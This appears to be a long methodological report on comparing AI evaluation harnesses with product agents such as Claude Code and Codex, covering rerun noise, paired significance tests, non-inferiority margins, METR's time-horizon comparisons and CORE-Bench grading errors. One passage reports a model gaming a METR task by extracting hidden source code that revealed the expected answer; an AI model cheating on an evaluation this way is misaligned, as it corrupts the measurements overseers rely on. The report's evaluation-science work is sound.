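Removing a product's safety filters would probably only raise its score, so a filtered product that outscores an unfiltered evaluation harness is still evidence that the harness underestimated the model. If the product scores 70% and the harness scores 62%, the evaluation missed at least 8 points, unless the gap is partly due to chance. An outsider can make this argument by comparing the product's score with a developer's published test score, provided that the tasks and other settings match.

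A tie or a product deficit needs more care. If 2 of 100 tasks are blocked, the blocks lower the product's score by at most 2 points, which may be small enough to ignore. If 12 are blocked, as in the example, a product that appears to trail by 6 points might have led by 6 without the blocks.

An outsider can also run the filtered model in both harnesses and compare the harnesses on the tasks that weren't blocked in either. This is a fair test of the harnesses, and it may exclude almost no code repair tasks. In security and biology, the remaining tasks may be few and unusually harmless, so a tie would be weak evidence about the dangerous ones. The outsider can then ask the developer to run the missing combinations and publish the scores and the number of blocked trials for each.

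## Telling a harness difference from run-to-run variation

Suppose both halves of a cross-run use the same model under equal limits, no filter interferes, and the product scores 3 points higher. The evaluator still can't attribute the difference to the product's harness, because running the product again on the same tasks could easily move its score by that much. A rerun, which repeats a run with nothing changed, shows how large this variation is.

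### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models through two simple harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each combination at two temperature settings and ran each of the twelve resulting set-ups ten times. Within a set-up, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. Someone comparing two of those runs could have mistaken a 5-point difference for the effect of a better harness, even though the harness was the same.

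Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate run-to-run variation. Qwen3-32B still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% in the same harness, because rounding and the way servers batch requests can change the model's output. A temperature of zero can also lower a model's score. DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness, so an evaluator who lowered the temperature to reduce noise would have underestimated the model by 11 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature for this purpose.

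Small differences early in a run can decide the result. In two runs at temperature zero on a task in Django, a web framework, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. It then planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

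These results may not carry over exactly to product agents. Claude Code and Codex compact the history, but neither harness in the study did, and Bjarnason and colleagues left the effect of compaction to later work. Their best set-up passed only about 64% of tasks. A model that passes 95% has fewer tasks that it might pass on one run and fail on the next, so its scores should vary less. Evaluators therefore need to rerun their own model in each harness they compare.

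Runs with similar total scores can pass different tasks. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs of GPT-4 on 300 tasks scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet 32.7% of the tasks passed in at least one run. The published figures imply that two runs had different results on about 36 tasks on average. That much disagreement would normally produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between runs, but the standard deviation of the six scores was only 0.5 points, probably by luck.

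*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends estimating rerun variation from per-task results, not from the spread of a few total scores. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, estimates based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of those based on per-task results.

### Comparing the harnesses task by task

Suppose the product and the evaluation harness each attempt the same 500 tasks once, with these results:

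| | Evaluation harness passes | Evaluation harness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Product passes | 376 | 40 |
| Product fails | 24 | 60 |

The product passes 416 tasks, or 83.2%, and the evaluation harness passes 400, or 80.0%. Let *n* be the number of tasks, *b* the number that only the product passes, and *c* the number that only the evaluation harness passes. The paired difference is

*d* = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = (40 − 24)/500 = 3.2 points

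To find its standard error, score each task +1 if only the product passes it, −1 if only the evaluation harness does, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is (*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*². Dividing by *n* and taking the square root gives

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = √(64 − 0.5)/500 ≈ 1.6 points

The 90% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, so it runs from about 0.6 to 5.8 points. If the evaluator had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, the standard error would have been 2.4 points. Pairing the scores by task removes the variation from tasks that are hard, or easy, in both harnesses.

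McNemar's test uses only the 64 tasks on which the harnesses disagreed. If neither harness were better overall, either would be equally likely to do better on each of those tasks. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 24, in either direction, would then be about 0.06, so the difference is not significant by the usual 0.05 standard.

The exact version of the test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked it in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. When there was no real difference, it gave a significant result only 2% of the time on average, although the standard allows 5%. They recommend the "mid-*p*" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. For 40 against 24, it gives *p* = 0.046, which would be significant. An evaluator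 should choose the version before seeing the results and give more weight to the interval than to whether the *p*-value is below 0.05.

Bootstrapping gives an interval by simulation. A script draws 500 tasks at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps both harnesses' results for each task together. It calculates the difference between the harnesses' scores, repeats the draw thousands of times, and takes the middle 90% of the differences as the interval. In this example, the interval would be nearly the same as the formula's. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling or the score is complicated, as METR's time horizon is.

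METR has summarised harness comparisons by the share of bootstrap samples in which one harness beats the other. Here the product would win in about 98% of samples. A share near 50% is harder to interpret, because the harnesses may be equally good or there may be too few tasks to detect a difference.

Readers who have only the two published totals can't count *b* and *c*. Wang found that, for many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is close to √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate. This formula gives 1.8 points for the example, close to the 1.6 from the full data. In CAIS's results on 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, Codex's 4.2-point lead with GPT-5.4 is about 2.3 standard errors by this formula, and its 14.7-point lead with GPT-5.4 nano is about 8. The smaller lead is worth checking with a rerun, but the larger one is very unlikely to be due to chance.

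### The smallest difference a task set can reveal

Before running any tasks, an evaluator can estimate how large a difference they would detect. At the 0.05 level, a measured difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

Let *f* be the share of tasks that flip between the two harnesses, so that *b* + *c* = *fn*. When the difference is small, the (*b* − *c*)²/*n* term hardly matters and the standard error is about √(*f*/*n*). The smallest difference detectable four times in five is therefore about

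2.8 × √(*f*/*n*)

Liu and Han measured a median *f* of 0.13 for harness swaps on 45 hard tasks. With that value, the result is 4.8 points for 445 tasks and 15 points for 45 tasks.

The figure for 45 tasks can't be right. If 13% of them flip, that is about 6 tasks, and even if all 6 favoured the product, its lead would be only 13 points. McNemar's exact test needs at least 6 flips in the same direction to reach significance, since 5 give a *p*-value of 0.0625. Liu and Han's exact calculation, with a flip rate of 14%, gives at most a 62% chance of detecting a difference with 45 tasks. An 80% chance requires at least 55 tasks, whatever the size of the difference.

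That calculation holds the flip rate fixed, but a very poor harness would raise it. If 12 of the 45 tasks passed only in the product and 1 passed only in the evaluation harness, the exact *p*-value would be 0.003. A small task set can therefore expose a serious fault, but it can't reliably detect a lead of about 4 points, the average for Claude Code and Codex over Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

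### What reruns can and cannot fix

Running each harness several times and averaging the results for each task reduces the noise. How much this helps depends on how many tasks flip between pass and fail by chance, as they would in a rerun of the same harness. Other tasks flip because one harness is better at them, and reruns don't remove that variation.

An evaluator can separate the two by measuring *r*, the average share of tasks that flip when each harness is rerun unchanged. With *K* runs of each harness, Miller's formula for the smallest detectable difference becomes, approximately,

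2.8 × √((*f* − *r* + *r*/*K*)/*n*)

The table below assumes *f* = 0.13 and *r* = 0.10. The right-hand column is for 66 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose flip rates may differ.

| Runs of each harness | Detectable difference, 445 tasks (points) | Detectable difference, 66 tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| No limit | 2.3 | 6.0 |

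On these assumptions, an evaluator could not reliably detect a 4-point lead with 66 tasks, however many times they reran them. Adding tasks reduces both kinds of variation, so evaluators should usually add tasks before adding reruns. Reruns are most useful when the task set is fixed and most flips are random.

In an example from SWE-bench Verified, Wang compares two versions of a model trained from the same checkpoint. With one result per task, the paired difference was a doubtful 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five successive checkpoints raised it to a clear 3.5.

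Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each agent it takes to detect a given difference in total scores. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes 9 runs to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. These run counts apply only to the 500 tasks in the study and don't account for the possibility that a different harness would score higher on another set of similar tasks.

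That possibility matters for an inability argument because the tasks stand in for dangerous work that nobody tested directly. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for basing its confidence intervals on rerun variation alone. If the leaderboard's ± figures also reflect only rerun variation, the earlier interval understates how uncertain the products' average 4-point lead would be on other command-line tasks.

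Counting five runs of one task as five separate tasks makes the confidence interval too narrow, because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. The same problem can arise when many tasks come from one codebase. Miller found that accounting for which questions shared a passage tripled the standard error on a reading test. A bootstrap can account for shared codebases by resampling whole codebases instead of single tasks.

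### Showing that the product has no important lead

In the 500-task example, finding no significant difference with McNemar's test doesn't show that the evaluation harness is as good as the product. A cross-run on five tasks can never reach significance on the exact test, however much better the product is.

Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports, published between 1992 and 1996, that either investigated whether treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was not significant. Only 23% used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

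No finite number of tasks can show that two harnesses are exactly equal. The evaluator instead has to fix a margin, *M*, which is the largest product lead that would not matter to the argument. The cross-run shows parity if the upper end of the 90% interval lies below it:

*d* + 1.645 × SE < *M*

If the product's true lead is *M* or more, this test wrongly shows parity at most about 5% of the time. Only the upper end matters, because an evaluation harness that beats the product doesn't weaken an inability argument. Medical statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes it as a one-sided equivalence test.

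With a margin of 5 points, the example does not show parity, because its interval reaches 5.8 points, and the difference is not significant on McNemar's exact test either. The table compares this result with three other possible ones.

| Tasks | Passed only by product | Passed only by evaluation harness | Product's lead (points) | 90% interval | McNemar's exact *p* | Parity within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
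| 500 | 40 | 24 | 3.2 | 0.6 to 5.8 | 0.06 | Not shown |
| 500 | 33 | 31 | 0.4 | −2.2 to 3.0 | 0.90 | Shown |
| 500 | 20 | 6 | 2.8 | 1.1 to 4.5 | 0.009 | Shown |
| 45 | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | −4.4 to 13.3 | 0.69 | Not shown |

In the third row, the product is clearly better, but by less than the margin. In the last row, the product could be ahead by 13 points despite the high *p*-value of 0.69.

If the harnesses are equally good and 13% of tasks flip between pass and fail, one run of each harness needs about 320 tasks for an 80% chance of showing parity within 5 points. Showing parity within 3 points takes about 890 tasks, and within 2 points about 2,000. If the product is really 2 points better, showing parity within 5 points also takes about 890 tasks.

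The safety argument should determine the margin. If the indicative threshold is 50% and the model scored 42% in the evaluation harness, an 8-point lead for the product agent would put the model at the threshold, so the margin has to be smaller than 8 points. A 5-point margin leaves 3 points for other errors, such as chance variation in the 42%. If the model had scored 47% in the harness, a 5-point margin would be too wide, because a lead within it could put the model above the threshold. If most of the tasks are easy, the margin should apply to the hard ones, since a small overall lead can include a large lead on those tasks.

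*Equivalence and noninferiority trials* advises medical researchers to specify and justify the margin beforehand. Otherwise, an evaluator who saw the interval end at 5.8 could decide that 6 points was acceptable. Liu and Han did change their margin after their runs on the larger task set, but in the safer direction, from 10 points to 5. They chose 5 because it was roughly the smallest difference that set could detect, which doesn't show whether a 5-point lead would matter to a safety decision.

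Two control runs make a parity result more convincing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of a model against itself, and the study it builds on also used changes with known effects. In a cross-run, the evaluator can analyse two runs of the evaluation harness as if they came from different harnesses, and the measured lead should be close to zero. The evaluator can then damage a copy of the harness, for instance by cutting every command's output to 200 lines. If the comparison doesn't detect damage that ought to matter, the tasks are probably too easy or too few, and a tie with the product is weak evidence of parity.

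### Testing many models and harnesses

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If the harnesses perform equally well, six independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant difference, and twenty have a 64% chance.

Holm's method corrects for this with stricter thresholds. With six comparisons, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, the next below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. Both methods' results depend on which tests the evaluator counts. One result in Arjmandi's study had an adjusted *p*-value of 0.013 when he counted four tests and 0.10 when he counted seven, so the evaluator should fix the list of comparisons in advance too.

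Correcting for multiple comparisons does not replace rerunning the tasks. In one run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han found a 3.4-point difference between two harnesses that remained significant after Holm's correction. Over two runs, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

An evaluator can claim that the evaluation harness matches the product on all six models without correcting for multiple comparisons, but only if all six intervals lie below the margin. If each comparison has an 80% chance of showing parity and the results are independent, all six will show it only 26% of the time. An evaluator who drops the models that didn't show parity can't still make the claim for all six.

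Using the best score among several products as the floor also biases the floor upward. Suppose three products are equally good, and each one's score on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, which corresponds to a rerun flip rate of about 13%. The highest of the three scores will be about 1 point too high on average. Rerunning the winner and using only the new score removes this bias.

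### Choosing tasks on which the agents had disagreed

Running every task once and then concentrating on those where the two harnesses disagreed changes what the comparison measures, though it can save money because tasks that both harnesses always pass or always fail only dilute a gap. Arjmandi took this approach when he raised the share of tasks on which two agents had disagreed from 9.4% of his suite to 30% of his final set.

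Suppose an evaluator keeps the 64 tasks that flipped in the 500-task example and adds 64 that didn't. In fresh runs, the product leads by 10 points on the flipped tasks and ties on the others. Its lead across these 128 tasks is 5 points, but on the original 500 it would be about 1.3 points, because the flipped tasks make up only 12.8% of them. To estimate the lead on the full set, the evaluator has to weight each group by its share of the original 500 tasks.

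Counting the first runs as results causes a worse error, as it also does when an evaluator keeps only the tasks that one harness failed. In the first runs, the product led by 25 points on the 64 flipped tasks. If all the flips were due to chance, fresh runs would show no lead on average, but averaging them with the first runs would still show a 12.5-point lead.

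## Results when evaluators set product agents beside their own harnesses

METR and the CORE-Bench team each ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in the harness they had used before. METR found no clear difference between the two. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published science, Claude Code nearly doubled the model's score. Both groups used the same model and product, so their results probably differ because of the tasks or the two evaluation harnesses.

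### How METR's time horizon works

METR reports time horizons, not pass rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks that took people between one second and about 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and one eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster. For most tasks, the length is the time skilled professionals needed to complete them.

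METR then has an agent attempt the tasks and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from a task's length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can manage. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

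The curve can also be used to convert a change in horizon into a change in pass rate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a *k* of about 0.8. At that slope, a harness that doubled the horizon would raise the pass rate on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes from 50% to about 64%. The gain would be smaller on much shorter or much longer tasks.

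This conversion works better for some horizons than for others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, so a slightly better harness could multiply a horizon in that range. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and Opus 4.5's of almost 5 hours are both outside it.

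### METR's runs in Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, using the Inspect SWE adapters. It compared these runs with its existing results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. In preliminary runs, each model had seemed to do better in that harness than in METR's other one.

Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens in each harness, and GPT-5 had 16 million. METR changed the products slightly by telling the agents how much of their budget remained, except on one family of tasks, and by retrying model requests that timed out. The runs were therefore closer to a comparison under equal limits than to a test of the products as shipped.

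METR next checked the transcripts of tasks on which a product had done much worse than METR's own harness, looking for technical faults. It found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. METR describes this search only for the products' failures, so any bias from the search probably favoured the products. METR also had a language model scan every run for cheating and manually reviewed the runs the model flagged.

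Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

To check whether the products needed more tokens, METR plotted each agent's score against the tokens used, counting unfinished runs as failures. Claude Code's curve had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary horizon barely changed, so the token budget probably doesn't explain why Claude Code didn't outperform METR's own harness.

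The transcripts suggest some other reasons. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, such as committing its changes to Git, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which allowed only a limited number of queries to a function, it used most of them in an automated script that failed to print the answers. These are anecdotes, and METR did not measure how much such mistakes lowered the scores.

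### How large a product lead could METR have missed?

METR's estimates for Claude Code and ReAct were almost equal, but its write-up gives no interval for the difference. A January note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026) gave a very wide 95% interval for Opus 4.5 alone, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, around a horizon estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. One of the measure's creators wrote in the note that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

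That estimate came from METR's original task suite, and the comparison used a newer one. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the newer suite, most results fell within the old intervals.

Pairing the results by task should make the comparison more precise than either horizon alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passes about a third, always fails another third and has mixed results on the rest. But METR describes the error bars for comparisons between models as only "a bit smaller".

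Suppose the ratio of the two horizons had a standard error of a factor of 1.5, which is probably optimistic for Opus 4.5. If the bootstrap results are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for Claude Code would run from about half of ReAct's horizon to twice it, and the interval for Codex from a third of Triframe's horizon to 1.3 times it. The Codex result is therefore stronger evidence against an important product lead, even though Claude Code's 50.7% looks more like a tie.

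How large a lead would matter depends on the safety argument. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected that OpenAI's models might reach a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 in a bad case. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying. A hidden product lead of up to 1.5 times would have raised the projection to no more than about 20 hours. Under the assumed standard error, the Codex comparison would rule out a lead that large, but the Claude Code comparison would not.

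The November report included its own comparison, in which the product did much worse. METR estimated a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in its usual harness. It could not run exactly the same tasks in both, and it suspected that Codex was designed for somewhat different workflows. The gap is large enough that the adapter may also have contributed. METR had also seen no major improvement over its own harnesses in earlier trials of Claude Code, first with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and later with Opus 4.

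### METR's caveats and its critics

METR called its wrappers for the two products "rough around the edges" and thought that small changes, such as prompting the agents not to give up early, might help them moderately.

METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might use the Codex harness much better. It chose GPT-5 to compare Codex with Triframe more directly, and doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the horizon. But even a smaller gain could matter to a safety decision, since a doubling corresponds to about 14 points near the horizon. The November result is somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is from the same line of models as GPT-5-Codex and still appeared to do worse in Codex.

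METR's third caveat is that its tests had no human input, unlike most customers' use of the products.

In April 2026, critics argued that METR's harness was very probably weaker than Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart had therefore understated the best available agents since 2025. Programmers had noticed a leap in what AI could do for them when Opus 4.5 arrived alongside a major Claude Code update. The critics had overlooked METR's comparison and corrected their article when a reader pointed it out. They had also mistaken Inspect for METR's harness. Inspect is the framework in which METR runs both its own harnesses and the products.

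A METR researcher replied that the organisation had tested both products, but agreed that its intervals were large and that it had too few long tasks. Part of the criticism still holds, because a suite with few long tasks could miss a real advantage that the products have on them.

The programmers' experience is weak evidence about the harness, though, because the new model and the Claude Code update arrived together and users could not tell which had caused the large improvement. METR held the model fixed and changed the harness, which is the right way to separate their effects. But its tests could not measure how much Claude Code helps a programmer who corrects it every few minutes.

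### Newer models are harder to compare

The February comparison covers two models from 2025. METR expected the difference to be modest for other recent models too and planned to keep checking. For each new model, it now chooses a harness from Claude Code, Codex, ReAct, Triframe and others using a small development set, fixes spurious failures, and then runs every task in a separate test set six times. Choosing the harness on separate tasks avoids the upward bias of picking the best of several scores.

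However, the old suite can't measure the strongest models well. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least that level, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If a model exceeds 16 hours in both harnesses, the results may tie only because the tasks are too short.

Cheating can also overwhelm a harness effect. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct and detected more cheating than it had for any other public model in that harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended enormously on how it scored such attempts:

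| Treatment of cheating attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating attempts as successes had raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR believes the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. If one harness's prompt discourages cheating, the scoring rule alone could therefore determine whether that harness scores higher or lower than the other in a cross-run. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for the Sol evaluation, but METR's summary reports no comparison with Codex.

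METR has since moved towards fewer and more varied tasks for some evaluations. In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly. Five tasks are too few to compare two harnesses by counting passes and failures.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a larger update published in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Product agents and evaluation harnesses would probably both score zero on that task, regardless of the quality of the harnesses.

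### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench draws its tasks from papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In the hardest version, the agent gets a paper's code and has to install its dependencies, run the code and answer questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that compares models in standard harnesses, tested models on CORE-Bench in a harness called CORE-Agent. HAL's team built CORE-Agent on a general agent library from Hugging Face to make switching models easy.

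Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini later ran it in Claude Code. HAL's team spent three days checking Carlini's result and confirmed it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025. Carlini also submitted results for three other models. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives more exact scores, all consistent with a set of 45 tasks.

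| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Claude Code's lead (points) | Lead in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | 13.3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | 17.8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | 35.6 | 16 |

Each score comes from a single run, but the lead for Opus 4.5 is hard to explain by chance. Given the totals, results could differ between the two harnesses on at most 36 tasks, split 26 to 10, and even then McNemar's exact test would give a *p*-value of 0.011. For Opus 4.1, the difference of four tasks cannot be significant, because even a split of 4 to 0 gives 0.125. The two Sonnet results lie in between, and whether they are significant depends on how many tasks passed only in CORE-Agent.

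Claude Code's winning run, with Opus 4.5, cost $87, while the leaderboard's two runs at 42.2% cost $153 and $169, though these figures ignore discounts for cached tokens. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the leaderboard's "high" reasoning setting allowed Claude models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and its entries for Claude Code don't list a setting. Longer reasoning might account for part of the gap in scores.

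The CORE-Agent results also put the models in the wrong order. Opus 4.5 scored 9 points below the older Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent but 36 points above it with Claude Code.

### The grading errors

Carlini also found faults in the grading. The benchmark accepted any answer within a range calculated from three manual runs of each task. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected valid interpretations.

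HAL's team reviewed the Claude Code answers to eight affected tasks and accepted them all. It removed a ninth task because the original paper's dataset was no longer online. The score rose from 78% to 95%, or 42 of the remaining 44 tasks.

Of the total rise from 42% to 95%, about 36 points came from the change of harness, along with any difference in reasoning settings, and about 18 came from the corrections. Only the 36-point difference was measured with the same grading for both harnesses.

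The 36-point gap may also misstate the harness effect, because the grading errors could have lowered CORE-Agent's score too. The leaderboard shows a corrected score only for the Claude Code run. CORE-Agent passed 19 tasks, so with corrected grading it would have scored between 43% (19 of 44) and 61% (27 of 44, if all eight disputed answers were right and had counted as failures). Claude Code's lead would then be between 34 and 52 points. It may be above 36, because HAL's team found that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code often solved tasks by a correct method the grader had not anticipated.

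The errors had gone unnoticed because early agents rarely got far enough to trigger them; the top score was about 20% when the benchmark came out. HAL's team had planned to open a second, private test set once an agent passed 80%. The uncorrected score was 78%, so the grading errors alone would have kept that test set closed.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

HAL's team suggested that Anthropic might have tuned the Claude 4.5 models for Claude Code. The CORE-Bench results partly fit this, since switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised scores by an average of 27 points for the two 4.5 models and 2 points for the two older ones. But METR also tested Opus 4.5, and it did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct. Tuning alone can't explain both results, unless it helps much more on CORE-Bench's tasks than on METR's, or carries over to a simple loop like ReAct but not to CORE-Agent.

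The team also suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but now hindered stronger ones. That would explain why Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4.1. However, Sonnet 4.5 scored 11 points above Sonnet 4 in the same harness, so the instructions did not hinder every newer model. Rerunning Opus 4.5 without them would be an easy way to test this.

The tasks probably account for some of the disagreement. Getting an unfamiliar codebase to run is everyday work for Claude Code's customers. METR's suite ranges more widely, across machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and some of its tasks penalize habits that do little harm in ordinary use, such as making queries freely. But METR's tasks are still mostly technical work in a command line, so the gap between adding 36 points on one set and nothing on the other probably also reflects a difference in the quality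 of the evaluation harnesses.

The main cause is most likely that those harnesses differ in quality. METR uses its harnesses to find out how much a model can do, and it picks one to suit each model. Triframe dates from the time of o1-preview, but METR had kept using it on newer reasoning models and checking for failures that the model didn't cause. METR's November report gives a small example of how such work helps. A simple harness that compacted its history seemed to do worse than METR's main one, and METR noted that the simple harness had been through far fewer rounds of improvement.

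HAL's team wanted to keep CORE-Agent the same across models so that their scores would be comparable, and had assumed that one harness would suit them all. But CORE-Agent became outdated as models improved, like Epoch AI's old harness for SWE-bench Verified. After the Claude Code result, the team began to consider looking for harnesses that suit particular models, as METR already did.

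## Results of studies that change only the harness

METR and the CORE-Bench team each compared a product with a harness of their own, so the results depended heavily on how good that one harness was. Other researchers have run several existing harnesses on the same models and tasks. Three of these studies, one by Liu and Han, one by Arjmandi and one by Ramp, a business-software company, compare a developer's product with a harness that an evaluator might plausibly use. The rest only compare products and open-source agents with one another.

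### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han ran six Chinese models and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with typed tools, a long system prompt and automatic compaction. All seven attempted the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the two hardest difficulty bands. Four also attempted a larger set with 445 scorable tasks. The three harness columns in the table show how many hard tasks each model passed in one run.

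| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code's lead over mini-SWE-agent, larger set (points, 90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19, 20 | 17, 18 | 17, 14 | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 | Not run |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | Not run |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | Not run |
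| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) |

Each harness came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points across the four models on the larger set, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The two scored this closely even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

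Most safety arguments concern one model, though, so they need that model's result rather than the average. Anthropic built Claude Code for Claude, and it connected to the Chinese models through a compatibility layer. Claude Code trailed slightly with both Qwen models and led slightly with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Opus 5.5. A test of whether the harness effect differed across the four models gave *p* = 0.06, so opposite effects may be cancelling out in the average.

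### Opus 5.5 in its own developer's product

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the study that ran in its own developer's product and in both other harnesses on both task sets. On the larger set, all three harnesses completed the same 391 tasks, in a random order drawn beforehand. Claude Code passed 372, OpenCode 365 and mini-SWE-agent 364. Claude Code passed 11 tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed, and failed 3 that mini-SWE-agent passed. McNemar's exact test gives *p* = 0.057, or 0.17 after Holm's correction.

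The interval for Claude Code's 2-point lead over mini-SWE-agent ends at 3.9, so the result shows parity within a 5-point margin. But 358 of the 391 tasks passed in all three harnesses, so only the other 33 could show a difference. Claude Code passed 14 of those and mini-SWE-agent passed 6, a gap of 24 points. That gap is not a fair estimate either, because the 33 tasks were selected using results from the same runs.

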